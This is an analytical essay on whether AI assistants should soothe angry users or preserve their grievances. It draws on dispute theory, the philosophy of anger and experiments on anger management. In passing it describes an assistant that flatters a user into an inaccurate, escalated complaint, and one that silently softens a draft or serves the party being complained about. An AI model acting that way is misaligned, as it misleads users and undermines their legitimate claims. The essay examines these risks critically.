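# Should AI assistants calm angry users or preserve their grievances?

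## Anger, grievance and the points at which an assistant can intervene

AI assistants are chat programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions and write text on request. People sometimes ask them for help with disputes, such as with a landlord who will not make a repair, a bank that has charged a fee twice, an employer or a former partner. These users are often angry and want help deciding what to do or what to send. The assistant may try to calm the user, suggest a kinder reading of what the other side did, or turn a furious draft into a civil one. Any of these may help, but any of them may also weaken the case of a user who was in the right, which benefits the other side.

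To tell these outcomes apart, one has to distinguish the anger, the belief behind it, and the message the person finally sends. In a hypothetical case, a tenant has had no heating for 19 days. The letting agent, who manages the flat for the landlord, promised two repair visits, but nobody came to either. The agent now asks the tenant to be patient.

### Anger and the grievance behind it

According to appraisal theory, a widely held view in psychology, emotions follow from a person's evaluation, or appraisal, of an event against their own goals and needs, rather than directly from the event. Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues (2003), in *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, drew four appraisals from earlier theories of anger: something blocks a goal, someone else is accountable for it, the treatment is unfair, and the person has some power over the situation. They added an urge to act against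 the obstacle or the wrongdoer. The tenant's case closely fits the four appraisals: the flat is cold, the agent failed to send anyone, a promise was broken twice, and a sharp enough letter might change things.

Anger also involves the body. *Functions of Anger in the Emotion System* (Roseman, 2018) describes a typical episode as combining thoughts about undeserved harm, a feeling of heat and of being about to explode, lowered brows, readiness to attack, and the aim of hurting the other person or forcing them to behave differently.

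Psychologists disagree about how many of these components anger needs. Kuppens and colleagues concluded that the components usually occur together but that none is strictly necessary or sufficient. According to the textbook chapter *Anger*, the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz went further and held that unpleasantness is the only appraisal anger requires. If he is right, some of the tenant's anger may come from being cold and sleeping badly, and an adviser can learn nothing about the agent's conduct from that part.

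A grievance is a person's belief that someone who can be held responsible has wronged them and owes them a remedy. It usually accompanies anger, but either can exist alone. A tenant who slept badly may snap at an agent who has done nothing wrong, and another may calmly believe that her landlord owes her three weeks' rent. Anger sometimes passes within minutes, whereas a grievance can last for years. A grievance can also be true or false, and it is legitimate if the facts and the relevant rules or moral norms support it, however it is expressed. If a tenant complains that an engineer missed two appointments, but the engineer came both times and the tenant was out, much of the grievance is unfounded, even if the anger is sincere. An assistant normally has only the tenant's account.

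Appraisal theory also implies that anger can fade for different reasons. The agent might repair the heating, or the tenant might learn that the fault lay elsewhere or conclude that nothing can be done. In Roseman's scheme, people who blame someone else for an unwanted event tend to feel anger if influencing it seems possible, and dislike if they see little prospect of doing so. So a user who leaves a conversation less angry may be better informed or may only have given up, and the drop in anger is the same either way.

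### From injury to dispute

A grievance is one stage in a longer process. In the standard account, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, the law and society scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) called the steps of this process naming, blaming and claiming. They argued that most potential disputes end long before they reach a court or complaints office.

Naming is the step at which a person recognises an experience as an injury. The paper's example is shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped seeing their condition as normal. A friend can end the matter at this step by telling the tenant that old flats are always cold in November, or help it proceed by pointing out that a dead boiler is a defect.

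Blaming turns the injury into a grievance. The person now believes that someone else is at fault, that a norm has been broken, and that something might be done about it, however unlikely that is in practice. Advice at this step can direct blame towards the agent, disperse it by pointing out that spare parts are scarce everywhere this winter, or turn it back on the tenant by suggesting that they should have rung sooner. Felstiner and colleagues observed that some processes, such as counselling, may remove a dispute's moral content and diffuse responsibility, while confrontation or a lawsuit may sharpen both.

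Claiming means voicing the grievance to the party held responsible and asking for a remedy. A tenant who has complained only to friends has not yet claimed anything. An adviser can stop a person here by saying that the matter is not worth the trouble, or help by explaining whom to write to and what to ask for. The claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects it in whole or in part. Delay also counts as rejection if the claimant takes it for resistance, so the agent's plea for patience may already be a rejection, depending on how the tenant interprets it. An assistant that explains the plea as an ordinary winter backlog influences that interpretation.

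Human advisers have always had this power. Felstiner and colleagues considered lawyers the most important of them. Drawing on other researchers' work, they described lawyers who "cool out" clients with consumer complaints by persuading them that the grievance is trivial, beyond remedy or not worth pursuing, sometimes because the lawyers fear offending local businesses that might become clients. They also described divorce lawyers who recommended litigation, which brought substantial fees, over difficult talks about reconciliation. But lawyers can also check a client's story against the facts and explain options the client did not know about. A client may arrive thinking the opponent made a mistake and leave believing the opponent acted in bad faith. This changes the dispute, even if neither the lawyer nor the opponent knows it.

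The three authors thought advice should lean toward action. They suspected that people pursue too few wrongs rather than too many, and wanted fewer barriers between injury and claim, though they conceded that action is not always right. Their framework cannot show when it is right, because it defines a grievance from the aggrieved person's side, so a mistaken grievance passes through the same stages as a sound one.

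### Three kinds of tone moderation

Tone moderation is anything an assistant or other software does to make a user feel less angry or write less angrily. It has three possible targets.

- **Soothing** aims at the feeling. The assistant tells the tenant that 19 days without heating sounds exhausting, and suggests a walk before replying.
- **Reinterpretation** aims at the user's view of what happened and who is to blame. The assistant suggests that the agent may be waiting on a contractor.
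- **Rewriting** aims at the wording of the message. The assistant takes out "useless" and puts in "disappointed".

Reinterpretation applies to the naming and blaming stages described above, and rewriting applies to claiming. Soothing isn't tied to any one stage. It appears to leave the tenant's beliefs unchanged, but it may affect whether the tenant takes the next step. A single reply can do all three, and the labels describe what an assistant attempts, whether or not it succeeds. Changing the tenant's view can help the tenant, who needs to know if the contractor really is at fault.

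Three related terms come from psychology. Reappraisal is changing how one thinks about an event to change how one feels about it. An assistant that offers a reinterpretation invites the user to do this. Self-distancing is going over one's own experience as an observer would, instead of reliving it. *Effects of positive reappraisal and self-distancing* uses the image of a "fly on the wall". A tenant can do this and still conclude that the agent behaved badly. Venting is expressing anger to discharge it. A draft the tenant never sends may be pure venting, in which case correcting its tone would miss its purpose. Experiments have to test whether any of these techniques works.

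Tone policing, by contrast, is a term from moral and political argument for dismissing or deflecting what someone says because of the emotion with which they say it. In *Tone-Policing and the Assertion of Authority* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Alice MacLachlan describes a listener who shifts attention from the content to the manner, then refuses to return to the content until the manner changes. That refusal separates tone policing from ordinary advice about tone, such as telling a colleague that jokes do not suit a funeral address. By this test, an assistant that offers the tenant a calmer wording is not tone policing, but it comes much closer if it refuses to discuss the heating until the tenant stops swearing.

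The boundary is less clear than the test suggests, because manner and message are hard to separate. *On Anger, Silence, and Epistemic Injustice* (Bailey, 2018) uses "tone management" for the broader expectation that members of subordinated groups keep their message within the listener's comfort zone if they want to be heard. An assistant that never refuses a request could still pass on that expectation by judging a letter by how comfortable it makes the recipient.

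### What the user may want

Whether a calmer message is better depends on what the tenant wants it to achieve. They may want to feel better tonight, to get a remedy such as the repair, money or an apology, or to stay on decent terms with an agent who will decide whether to renew the lease. They may also want to put the failure on record in case the matter goes further. The US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), advises customers that a complaint letter does this and helps preserve any legal rights they have. Finally, they may want the agency to change how it handles repairs so that the next tenant does not spend November in a cold home.

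Some of these sit together easily. An exact record usually helps a person who later seeks a remedy. Others pull apart:

- A letter that lists dates and broken promises makes a good record and may strain the relationship. Vaguer wording spares the agent and is worth little as evidence.
- Feeling better may take away the motive to pursue a remedy. The tenant may also need to write something tonight that it would be unwise to send.
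- A quick private settlement gets the tenant warm and may leave the agency's habits as they were. Felstiner and colleagues saw the same conflict in the courts, where people injured by a defective product may want the manufacturer to change its production process and can win only money.

People's aims also change during a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues noted that victims of job discrimination often want only the job at first, but become willing to settle for money after delay and frustration. An assistant therefore cannot infer a user's aim from how angry the first message is, but it can ask.

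### One complaint in four drafts

The substance of a complaint has five parts: what happened, who is responsible, which rule or promise they broke, what the writer demands, and by when with what consequence. Suppose that the invented tenant's heating failed on 3 November, and that on 22 November the tenant writes this:

> I have had no heating for NINETEEN DAYS. You manage this flat for the landlord. You promised me an engineer on the 10th and again on the 17th, and nobody turned up. Now you have the nerve to tell me to be patient? You are useless and your firm is a joke. Under the tenancy agreement the landlord has to keep the heating working. Get it fixed by the 27th or I go to the council. And I want money off the rent for every day of this.

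It is rude, and it is complete. A firm rewrite drops the insults and keeps the rest:

> The heating has not worked since 3 November, 19 days ago. As the landlord's agent, you promised an engineer on 10 November and again on 17 November, but nobody came. The tenancy agreement requires the landlord to keep the heating working. Please have it repaired by 27 November and confirm a rent reduction for the days without heating. If it is still broken after that date, I will report it to the council.

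A soft rewrite is more pleasant to receive:

> I hope you're well. I know how busy you must be at this time of year. I just wanted to check in about the heating, which has been off for a little while now. There seems to have been a mix-up over the appointments. I do understand that these things take time, and I'd be grateful for any update.

An escalated rewrite goes the other way:

> You have deliberately left me without heating for 19 days to force me out of my home. You lied about sending an engineer on 10 and 17 November. This is harassment and a criminal breach of the tenancy agreement. Repair the heating and refund all the rent I have ever paid within 24 hours, or I will sue you personally and call the police.

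| Part of the substance | Angry draft | Firm rewrite | Soft rewrite | Escalated rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 19 days, two missed visits | Same | No dates, no number of days | Same facts, plus a motive the tenant cannot show |
| Who is responsible | Agent, acting for landlord | Same | Nobody | Agent, accused of intent |
| Rule or promise broken | Promised visits, tenancy agreement | Same | None | Adds lying, harassment and crime |
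| Demand | Repair and rent reduction | Same | An update | Repair and all rent ever paid |
| Deadline and consequence | 27 November, council | Same | None | 24 hours, court and police |

The soft rewrite is politely worded throughout, so it is easy to overlook what it loses. "Mix-up" is its most damaging word, because it makes two broken promises sound like something nobody did. The escalated rewrite contains no insults, so a filter that looked only for rude words would pass it. Yet it is the least accurate of the four, and it makes several accusations that the agent can easily deny. An assistant prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, might well produce it.

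A complaint can be polite without being softened. The FTC tells customers to be polite and reasonable because the person who reads the letter probably did not cause the problem. Its sample letter still describes the fault, asks for a specific remedy, and gives a date after which the customer will contact a consumer protection agency. The template has no separate line for the rule or promise broken, though several of its suggested phrases, such as billing the wrong amount, imply one. The FTC's guide to resolving consumer problems recommends being "calm, polite, and persistent" and keeping notes of what each employee promised to do.

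The choice between the firm and soft versions can affect what the landlord is formally required to do. In England the Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*, statutory since April 2024, binds landlords who belong to the Ombudsman's scheme, which leaves out many private landlords and perhaps this tenant's. The Code defines a complaint as "an expression of dissatisfaction, however made", and the resident need not use the word. The landlord must acknowledge a complaint within five working days and normally give a full response within ten more. A "service request", which only asks the landlord to put something right, is not a complaint, and the landlord need only record, monitor and review it. The angry draft plainly expresses dissatisfaction, but a landlord could treat the soft one as a service request, and then the complaint deadlines would not apply. The insults are also risky, because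 landlords may restrict contact with residents whose behaviour they judge unacceptable, though they must be able to show their reasons and any restriction must be proportionate.

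## Philosophical arguments about anger and civility

The firm version of the tenant's letter kept every fact and demand and left out only the anger. Philosophers disagree about whether the tenant loses anything when the anger is removed. Some, in a tradition that goes back to the Stoics, think the tenant would be better off without the feeling as well as the insults. Others, in a tradition that comes largely from Black and feminist thought, argue that anger can be the right response to a real wrong, and that people who recommend calm often overlook what they are asking the angry person to give up.

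### The case against anger

The classic argument against anger is *On Anger*, by the Roman Stoic Seneca, from the first century AD. Aristotle and his followers thought a good person would feel moderate anger at the right people, but the Stoics wanted no anger at all. Seneca's main reason was that once anger takes hold, the mind cannot stop itself, and an angry man will accept injury to himself if he can injure his enemy. One of his examples is Gnaeus Piso, a Roman commander who sentenced a soldier to death for coming back from leave without his companion, assuming the soldier had killed him. The companion turned up just before the execution, and the centurion in charge took both men back to Piso. Seneca says Piso found no offence and so invented one for each of the three men. He had the soldier killed because the sentence already stood, the companion for having caused it, and the centurion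 for disobeying an order.

Seneca considered the first jolt of feeling involuntary and did not blame people for it. He thought it turns into anger only when the person accepts that someone has wronged them and that they should take revenge. A person can withhold that acceptance, so his chief remedy was delay. Telling the tenant to leave the draft until morning is Stoic advice, though the tenant can take it without agreeing that anger is always a mistake.

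The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum revived the argument in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), with a more exact account of what is wrong with anger. She holds that anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that this wish can take either of two "roads". On the road of payback, the angry person imagines that the wrongdoer's suffering will make good the damage. Nussbaum calls this "magical thinking" (quoted in Thomason's review of the book). Getting the agent sacked, for example, would not heat the tenant's flat. On the road of status, the angry person treats the injury as a loss of rank and tries to push the wrongdoer lower. This can work, because one person's relative rank rises when another's falls, but Nussbaum considers it narcissistic. The tenant's dispute would then be about the tenant's standing instead of the boiler.

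Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger. Prospect's review of *Anger and Forgiveness* quotes her description of the thought: "How outrageous. Something should be done about that." The person registers the wrong and turns to repairing the damage or preventing more of it. Nussbaum's model is Martin Luther King, whose speeches were impassioned but, in her reading, contained no wish for the wrongdoers to suffer. According to Boston Review's *Anger and the Politics of the Oppressed*, she also concedes that ordinary anger can signal that oppressed people recognise a wrong done to them, and can move them to protest. She objects to holding on to the wish for payback after anger has served these purposes.

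Nussbaum is stricter about anger in her chapter on dealings with strangers, employers and businesses, where many complaints arise. She agrees with the Stoics that most slights in this part of life do not deserve anger. She thinks serious damage to a person's health or livelihood does matter, but she would leave it to the law. By that standard, the agent's tactless plea for patience is not worth getting angry about, but a formal complaint about 19 days without heating is justified.

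### Meekness and clear judgement

Pettigrove (2012), in *Meekness and 'Moral' Anger*, recommends meekness, which most people now consider a weakness. He takes the term from David Hume and other eighteenth-century moralists, who used it to mean self-control combined with goodwill. He defines a meek person as someone who "characteristically responds in a calm and kindly fashion to aggravating treatment". Such a person can get angry, but does so slowly, calms down quickly, and does not act on the anger.

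Pettigrove distinguishes meekness from traits that look similar. A person who holds back for fear of punishment is servile, and someone who no longer cares or has given up hope isn't meek either. If a tenant sends a soft letter of complaint because the agent might not renew the lease, the tenant is afraid, and an adviser who praises the letter's gentle tone has misread it. Meek people still recognise that they have been wronged. Pettigrove cites Thomas Bilney, a priest whom the English authorities burned for preaching Protestant doctrines, and King Charles I, who told his son to forgive his executioners. Both knew their treatment was reprehensible, but neither thought anger was the proper response.

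He argues that meekness benefits meek people themselves as well as others. They can take criticism, keep friendships and do business with people whose faults they already know. Most of his everyday examples, though, involve spouses, friends, parents and public figures, who have a relationship or a position to protect. He also counts it as a benefit that meek people are ready, on suitable occasions, to give up a right for the sake of peace. That readiness in tenants would benefit their landlord, but whether it benefits the tenants depends on which occasions are suitable and whether anyone ever gives up anything for them in return.

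Another argument against anger is that it distorts thinking. In a passage that the philosopher Amia Srinivasan quotes, Pettigrove remarks that a person angry about work may come home and kick the cat, and is also more likely to believe that the cat deserves it. *Reframing Affective Injustice* (Hildebrand and Jackson, 2025) summarises psychological findings, collected by Pettigrove and Koji Tanaka, that angry people assign too much responsibility to others, rely more on stereotypes, and are slower to change their minds when the evidence should persuade them. People also do not need anger to recognise a wrong. In *Anger and moral judgment*, Pettigrove and Tanaka point to patient people who feel no anger at some wrongs and can still judge them to be wrong.

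These findings give an adviser much more reason to check a complaint's claims about motive and blame than to doubt its dates. Anger could easily lead the tenant to think that the agent left the flat cold on purpose, but it is less likely to make the tenant miscount the missed appointments.

### Anger that fits the wrong and still does harm

*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union. The writer James Baldwin argued that Black Americans had built the country's wealth under the whip and for nothing. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr., did not dispute the history, but asked what anyone should now do about it and warned that a radical confrontation would end in a fight. Srinivasan calls this reasoning the counterproductivity critique: people should not be angry, because their anger makes things worse for them. She grants,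 for the sake of argument, that anger generally does make things worse, and asks what follows.

Srinivasan starts from how people ordinarily discuss anger. Suppose a friend is angry that you were late, and you reply that you had warned her you would be. You are both discussing whether your lateness is a good reason for anger. This is an intrinsic reason, because it concerns whether the anger fits what happened. Instrumental reasons concern the anger's effects, and people notice when someone swaps one kind for the other. If an unfaithful lover says that anger will only lead to more cheating, the prediction may be correct, but the lover has changed the subject, which Srinivasan considers a second wrong.

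She calls anger apt when it fits, and gives partial conditions for this. There must be a genuine moral violation, not just a disappointed wish. The angry person must know about the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. If the engineer did come, a tenant with good reason to believe otherwise is excusably angry, but the anger does not fit. So an assistant that has heard only the tenant's side can say at most that the anger would be apt if the account is right.

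Srinivasan also rejects Nussbaum's premise that anger always includes a wish for payback. A woman whose friend has betrayed her may want the friend to recognise the pain she caused. Recognising it will probably hurt, so in a sense the woman wants her friend to suffer, but she would get no satisfaction from hearing that the friend had broken a leg. If anger can aim at recognition, Nussbaum's two roads do not cover every case. Nussbaum could answer that an admission of wrongdoing is valuable because it makes better conduct more likely, so demanding one is transition-anger. That answer works well for the agent, whom the tenant must deal with again. It seems less convincing for a former partner whom the user never expects to see again, but whose apology might still matter a great deal.

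Srinivasan argues that fitting anger can matter even when it does no good. She compares it to appreciating beauty, which has a value beyond knowing that something is beautiful. She imagines a person who holds all the correct moral beliefs and does everything duty requires, but feels nothing in the face of injustice. This person has done no wrong, yet something seems to be missing. Anger is also a form of communication, a way of asking others to join in condemning what happened. Readers who don't sense that the imagined person lacks anything will probably resist the argument for the value of fitting anger, because it relies heavily on that example.

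If apt anger has some value, then a person whose anger is both apt and harmful has real reasons to feel it and real reasons not to. The harm does not show that the anger was a mistake. Victims of injustice then have to choose between responding fully to the world as it is and improving their position in it. Srinivasan calls this forced choice affective injustice, a wrong on top of the original one. She writes that giving up anger may sometimes be worthwhile but is still a sacrifice, and that critics of anger owe an argument for why prudence should always come first.

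Her main concern is systematic injustice such as racism and sexism, and it is unclear how much of her argument applies to a tenant whose letting agent misses appointments. In a footnote she considers a victim of racism whose anger would dangerously raise his blood pressure. She is inclined to call this affective injustice too, but is open to a narrower definition, on which the harm must come from other people treating the person's emotions unjustly. A Black tenant would meet that definition if the agent heard his ordinary complaint as a threat, but a tenant whose agent simply dislikes rude letters perhaps would not. Mills (2019), in *Family Abuse and the Pressure to Forgive*, applies the idea to private life, arguing that relatives can harm abuse victims by pressing them to forgive.

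Katie Stockdale is more sceptical. In *(Why) Do We Need a Theory of Affective Injustice?* (2024) she asks how the concept differs from psychological oppression, which scholars had already studied at length. Hildebrand and Jackson report her point that people constantly choose between fitting and prudent emotions in everyday life. That seems right. A customer who suppresses her irritation to get a refund has made such a choice, and few would say that the shop wronged her a second time by making her choose.

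### Feeling anger and showing it

Srinivasan thinks anger can't always be cleanly separated from the behaviour that expresses it, so she disagrees with critics who would accept the tenant's anger and object only to the shouting. For some people, depending on how they grew up, raising their voice is part of being angry, and they would need long retraining to feel anger without showing it. She adds that for Baldwin and other great speakers, cutting language seems to have been part of the anger itself.

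Hildebrand and Jackson defend the separation. They distinguish anger that a person merely feels, angry action guided by moral principles, and angry action without such restraint. They object only to the last, and say a victim can feel furious while working effectively for a remedy. They also note that people express anger differently. Americans associate it with yelling and hitting, Belgians with ignoring people and withdrawing. This variation leads them to doubt that aptness is a useful measure, since one self-respecting person may answer a nasty remark with a shout and another with silence, and it is hard to say which response is proportionate. They conclude that people have a right to express anger within moral limits, and that nobody should silence them for it, but that it is "still probably better all things considered to cultivate it away".

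Separating anger from the complaint looks easier in writing than Srinivasan suggests, because a tenant can swear at the screen and then send a firm letter. Her argument is stronger for phone calls and meetings, where people can't revise their words before the other person hears them. The doubts about measuring anger also matter less here than they might elsewhere, because an adviser can find out whether two appointments were missed without deciding how angry a person ought to be.

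### Anger as a claim on the listener

Srinivasan set aside the benefits of anger to make her argument, but other writers put them at the centre. In *The Uses of Anger*, a 1981 speech about women's responses to racism, the poet Audre Lorde described anger as a source of energy and clearer sight if people focus it precisely. She distinguished hatred, which aims at destruction, from anger between peers, which aims at change. If she is right, Nussbaum's account of anger actually describes hatred. Lorde also told of a white woman at a conference who asked her to say how she felt, but not too harshly, or the woman would be unable to hear her. Lorde wondered whether the obstacle was her manner or the prospect that the woman might have to change her life.

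The philosopher Marilyn Frye observed in *A Note on Anger* (1983) that anger needs uptake, meaning that someone has to receive it as anger about something. In one of her examples, a woman has carefully adjusted her car's carburettor and sees a filling-station attendant start tampering with it. She angrily tells him to stop, and he calls her a crazy bitch. The conversation is now about her sanity rather than the carburettor. Frye thought that people grant uptake selectively. Anger implies a claim to authority over some matter, so others may take a woman's anger seriously when it concerns her children but dismiss it when it concerns her car.

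An assistant can withhold uptake while being kind. If the tenant sends a furious message about the heating and the reply covers only stress and breathing exercises, the reply treats the anger as a symptom. Like the attendant's answer, it moves the conversation from the event to the person.

Myisha Cherry develops Lorde's view in *The Case for Rage* (2021). She distinguishes several kinds of anger at racial injustice by their target, aim and underlying outlook, and defends the kind she calls Lordean rage. It targets those who take part in racism, aims at change, and rests on the belief that nobody is free while others are not. She does not defend other kinds, such as anger that aims to eliminate its target or anger only about wrongs to oneself. Critics may feel that Cherry has made her task easy by building good aims into the definition. Still, the definition shows how close the two camps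 are, since Cherry's rage and Nussbaum's transition-anger both aim at change and differ mainly over whether the anger should last. King in a way belongs to both camps. *Love Anger and Racial Injustice*, an essay on Cherry's website, explains that the love King preached was an attitude of goodwill and respect, which did not require liking anyone and included resistance to injustice.

*Calm down, you'll make it worse* (2025) applies Srinivasan's argument to Nussbaum and concludes that transition-anger is itself a form of affective injustice. This charge is strongest when people demand the transition only from victims. Nussbaum recommends it to everyone, including those with power, so she can deny singling victims out. She would still have to admit that her advice is a heavier burden for people who have more to be angry about.

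### What it costs to calm down

Following advice to calm down takes work. *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation* (Archer and Mills, 2019) examines that work by going through the standard techniques psychologists list for managing emotion and considering what burden each would place on a victim of oppression.

Avoiding situations that provoke anger can cut a person off from social life. A British Pakistani man who keeps away from racist colleagues will be less angry, but will also miss conversations in which he might have changed something. Distraction deprives people of information. A woman who stops listening to sexist talk at work may not learn which colleague she should never be alone with. Reappraisal can persuade people that nothing wrong happened. It can also backfire, because someone who takes a broader view of one incident may notice that it belongs to a long series.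 Self-distancing preserves the judgement that something wrong happened, but Archer and Mills think it weakens the accusation, since "you wronged me" is more forceful than "you have done wrong". Suppression hides the bad feeling without removing it, and studies link it to poorer health and memory.

Distraction, reappraisal and suppression each have a counterpart in what an assistant can do. Soothing often works by distraction. Reinterpretation carries the risks of reappraisal, since the tenant may accept an innocent explanation that nobody has evidence for. Rewriting is closest to suppression, but only partly resembles it. The studies concern people who keep a strong feeling out of their faces and voices while they feel it, and a tenant who rants to a chatbot and then edits a letter has suppressed very little.

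Archer and Mills concede that counting to ten does no harm, since they regard it as managing communication more than emotion, and that every technique on their list may suit someone at some time. They conclude that people often do nothing wrong in calming themselves for their own sake, but that it can be unjust for someone else to ask them to, even for their benefit. They would prefer the people who react badly to justified anger to learn to manage their own reactions. They also argue that staying calm does not guarantee a hearing, citing Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who met a furious response when he knelt quietly during the national anthem to protest against police violence.

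One objection is that a tenant whose heating is off cannot wait for the agent to become a better listener. Archer and Mills have shown that calming down has drawbacks, but it may still be the least bad option on a given evening. Their evidence also concerns people who repeatedly face the same kind of injury. A customer with one wrong bank charge can put it out of mind for a night without losing any understanding of how banks treat people like them.

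### Civility and the people who find it easy

Critics of angry complaints often appeal to civility, which philosophers define in different ways. Cheshire Calhoun, in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000), treats it as displaying respect, tolerance and consideration, not just feeling them. People can do this only through signs that both sides understand, such as letting someone finish a sentence. This explains why an insult can matter even when the complaint is correct. Relying on shared signs also has a weakness, because they depend on a society's customs. Where custom expects some people to defer to others, a tenant who writes as an equal may seem rude.

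In *Mere Civility* (2017), the political theorist Teresa Bejan defends a less demanding standard, which she takes from Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century founder of Rhode Island. Williams thought that many of his neighbours were damned, told them so, and went on living and arguing with them. Mere civility is the minimum of decent behaviour that keeps such disagreement going, and it is compatible with a very low opinion of the other side. The tenant's angry letter nearly meets this standard. The tenant would need to remove only "useless" and the joke about the firm, and could keep the capital letters and the sarcasm about patience.

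Iris Marion Young doubted that norms of calm speech are neutral. In her work on democratic discussion, including *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she argued that people can get into a meeting and still find that nobody takes them seriously. Listeners tend to associate objectivity with a dispassionate manner, and they give less weight to the claims of speakers who show anger or hurt. Educated, middle-class people, and white men in particular, have usually had more practice at speaking dispassionately. Srinivasan similarly thinks that appeals to "civility" in politics work in practice as appeals to the status quo.

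Civility can be defended well against this objection, at least in complaints, because norms against abuse protect the employee who opens the letter. As the FTC reminds customers, that employee probably did not cause the problem. Bejan's minimum gives this protection while placing little burden on the complainant. Young's objection applies much more strongly to demanding standards, which require a letter to sound composed and friendly as well as be free of abuse.

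AI assistants give almost anyone access to the manner Young described. A tenant who has never written a formal letter can now send one that reads like a solicitor's, which reduces the advantage that people at ease in institutions have over that tenant. But if most complaints arrive in composed prose, staff may become less willing to read rougher ones from people who write without an assistant.

### Tone policing and fair requests

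In tone policing, the listener concludes from a person's anger that their complaint is false or needs no answer, but neither conclusion follows. In Srinivasan's example, a man who dismisses a woman as shrill looks for the cause of her anger in her character and never considers her reasons for it. Srinivasan thinks that a well-meaning person who talks only about the effects of anger can also overlook an angry person's reasons, even without contempt.

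A request to stop abuse is different, because it concerns how one person treats another. A bank employee can ask a caller to stop calling her an idiot and still agree to deal with the double charge. By MacLachlan's test, her request would become tone policing if she refused to discuss the charge until the caller sounded calmer. Ending a call after repeated insults can also be fair, provided the bank still investigates and the caller has another way to reach it. But it is unfair if staff hang up sooner on callers with certain accents.

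Srinivasan's remarks on violence provide a principle for this distinction. She argues that when violence is wrong, it is wrong because it breaks a moral prohibition, so people can condemn it without relying on the counterproductivity critique. The same reasoning applies to threats and slurs in a complaint. The tenant should not threaten the agent's children, even if it would get the boiler fixed. Sarcasm, bluntness and capital letters break no such prohibition, so an adviser can object only that they may not work, which is an empirical claim and may be false.

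### Advice from someone who is not the target

An assistant that suggests a calmer letter is not the target of the tenant's insults, so unlike the agent, it has no claim of its own to gentler treatment. It also does not belong to the group that did the wrong, whereas Buckley did in Srinivasan's example. It recommends calm for the tenant's sake, but the counterproductivity critique is also based on the angry person's own interests. Srinivasan aimed her objection to that critique at sincere sympathisers as well as hostile critics, so good intentions do not exempt the assistant.

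Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, argue that conversational AI should not regulate users' emotions, except in uses such as psychotherapy and education. They write that anger helps people recognize what they value and moves them to act, so a system that soothes it by default may make people feel better without addressing the wrong done to them. A friend decides whether to calm or encourage someone partly by knowing them, and may encourage anger in a person who rarely stands up for herself but temper an arrogant person's pride. Chatbots, in their view, cannot understand the emotion or judge whether it is reasonable, and nobody can hold a chatbot responsible for getting it wrong.

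Complete abstention is hard to imagine in practice, because even a reply that ignores the tenant's anger is a response to it, and may hurt. The claim about understanding was easier to make about the chatbots of 2022 than about present systems, which can ask what happened and check the answer against a lease. The points about responsibility and character apply better to present systems. An assistant with no history of the user cannot tell whether they complain about everything or have finally lost patience after years in a cold flat.

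A chatbot also differs from a friend in how many people it influences. Monrad (2024), a Danish sociologist of emotion, asked ChatGPT a range of questions about appropriate and inappropriate anger. It recommended calm private conversation, breathing exercises, positive self-talk and constructive solutions. For anger at work, it suggested keeping one's career in mind and perhaps going to HR, but did not mention workers' rights, unions or collective protest. Her questions about managing anger were general, which invited general answers. Someone who asked about unpaid wages might have got different ones, so her results are weak evidence about real disputes. But her concern about spread is sound, because a friend who always counsels patience affects a few people, whereas a chatbot with the same habit affects millions. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025), on software that recognises emotions,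 describes a related danger it calls emotional imperialism, in which a dominant group imposes its own emotional norms and marks those of a marginalised group as inferior. It also warns that such software can estrange people from their own feelings, though it grants that the software can help them recognise and regulate emotions.

An adviser can accept all of these arguments and still recommend calm, but they affect how to recommend it. Archer and Mills distinguish choosing calm from being asked for it, which favours making an offer that the user can decline. An assistant can write the firm letter and say what it removed, but if it softens the draft silently, it has made the choice for the tenant. "The agent may use the insults as an excuse not to answer" gives the same practical advice as "Anger won't help", but it leaves the agent responsible for that reaction instead of treating it as a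 fact of nature. Since anger is apt only if the wrong took place, the assistant should ask what happened before trying to change how the tenant feels about it.

If the letting agency supplies the chatbot, the tenant is getting advice from the party that caused the anger and gains when tenants drop their complaints. Srinivasan suspected that calls for calm are often attempts at control, and a tenant who hears one from the agency's own software has good reason to suspect the same.

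## Experiments on calming an angry person

The philosophers disagreed about whether an angry person should calm down, but mostly assumed that the person could. Psychologists have tested this assumption and found fairly good evidence for techniques that relax the body, and weaker evidence for techniques that change how a person sees an event. What happens to the grievance is much less clear, because researchers usually count any drop in anger as a success.

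### Relaxing the body

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It sorted activities by their effect on bodily arousal, such as heart rate and muscle tension. Deep breathing, meditation and slow yoga lower arousal, while jogging, cycling and hitting a punching bag raise it. Effects were measured as Hedges's g, the difference in standard deviations between people who did and did not do the activity, or between the same people before and after it. A negative g means less anger, hostility or aggression.

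| Activities and studies | Average effect (g) | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising arousal, all studies | −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.09 | 146 |
| Lowering arousal, all studies | −0.63 | −0.82 to −0.43 | 299 |
| Lowering arousal, participants provoked first | −0.22 | −0.45 to 0.00 | 18 |
| Lowering arousal, participants not provoked | −0.68 | −0.90 to −0.46 | 265 |
| Lowering arousal, participants rated themselves | −0.68 | −0.89 to −0.46 | 271 |
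| Lowering arousal, other people rated them | −0.10 | −0.44 to 0.24 | 23 |
| Lowering arousal, with work on thoughts as well | −0.73 | −0.98 to −0.48 | 221 |
| Lowering arousal, body only | −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.17 | 78 |
| Lowering arousal, led by a digital device | −0.40 | −0.50 to −0.30 | 36 |

At face value, the overall figure for calming activities means the average person who did one ended up less angry or aggressive than nearly three quarters of those who did not. But most participants had not just been provoked. When researchers provoked participants first, the benefit was about a third as large and may have been zero. Kjærvik and Bushman still write that calming worked "even when participants were provoked", which is more than their numbers support. A tenant who has just read the agent's plea for patience is more like the provoked participants than the others.

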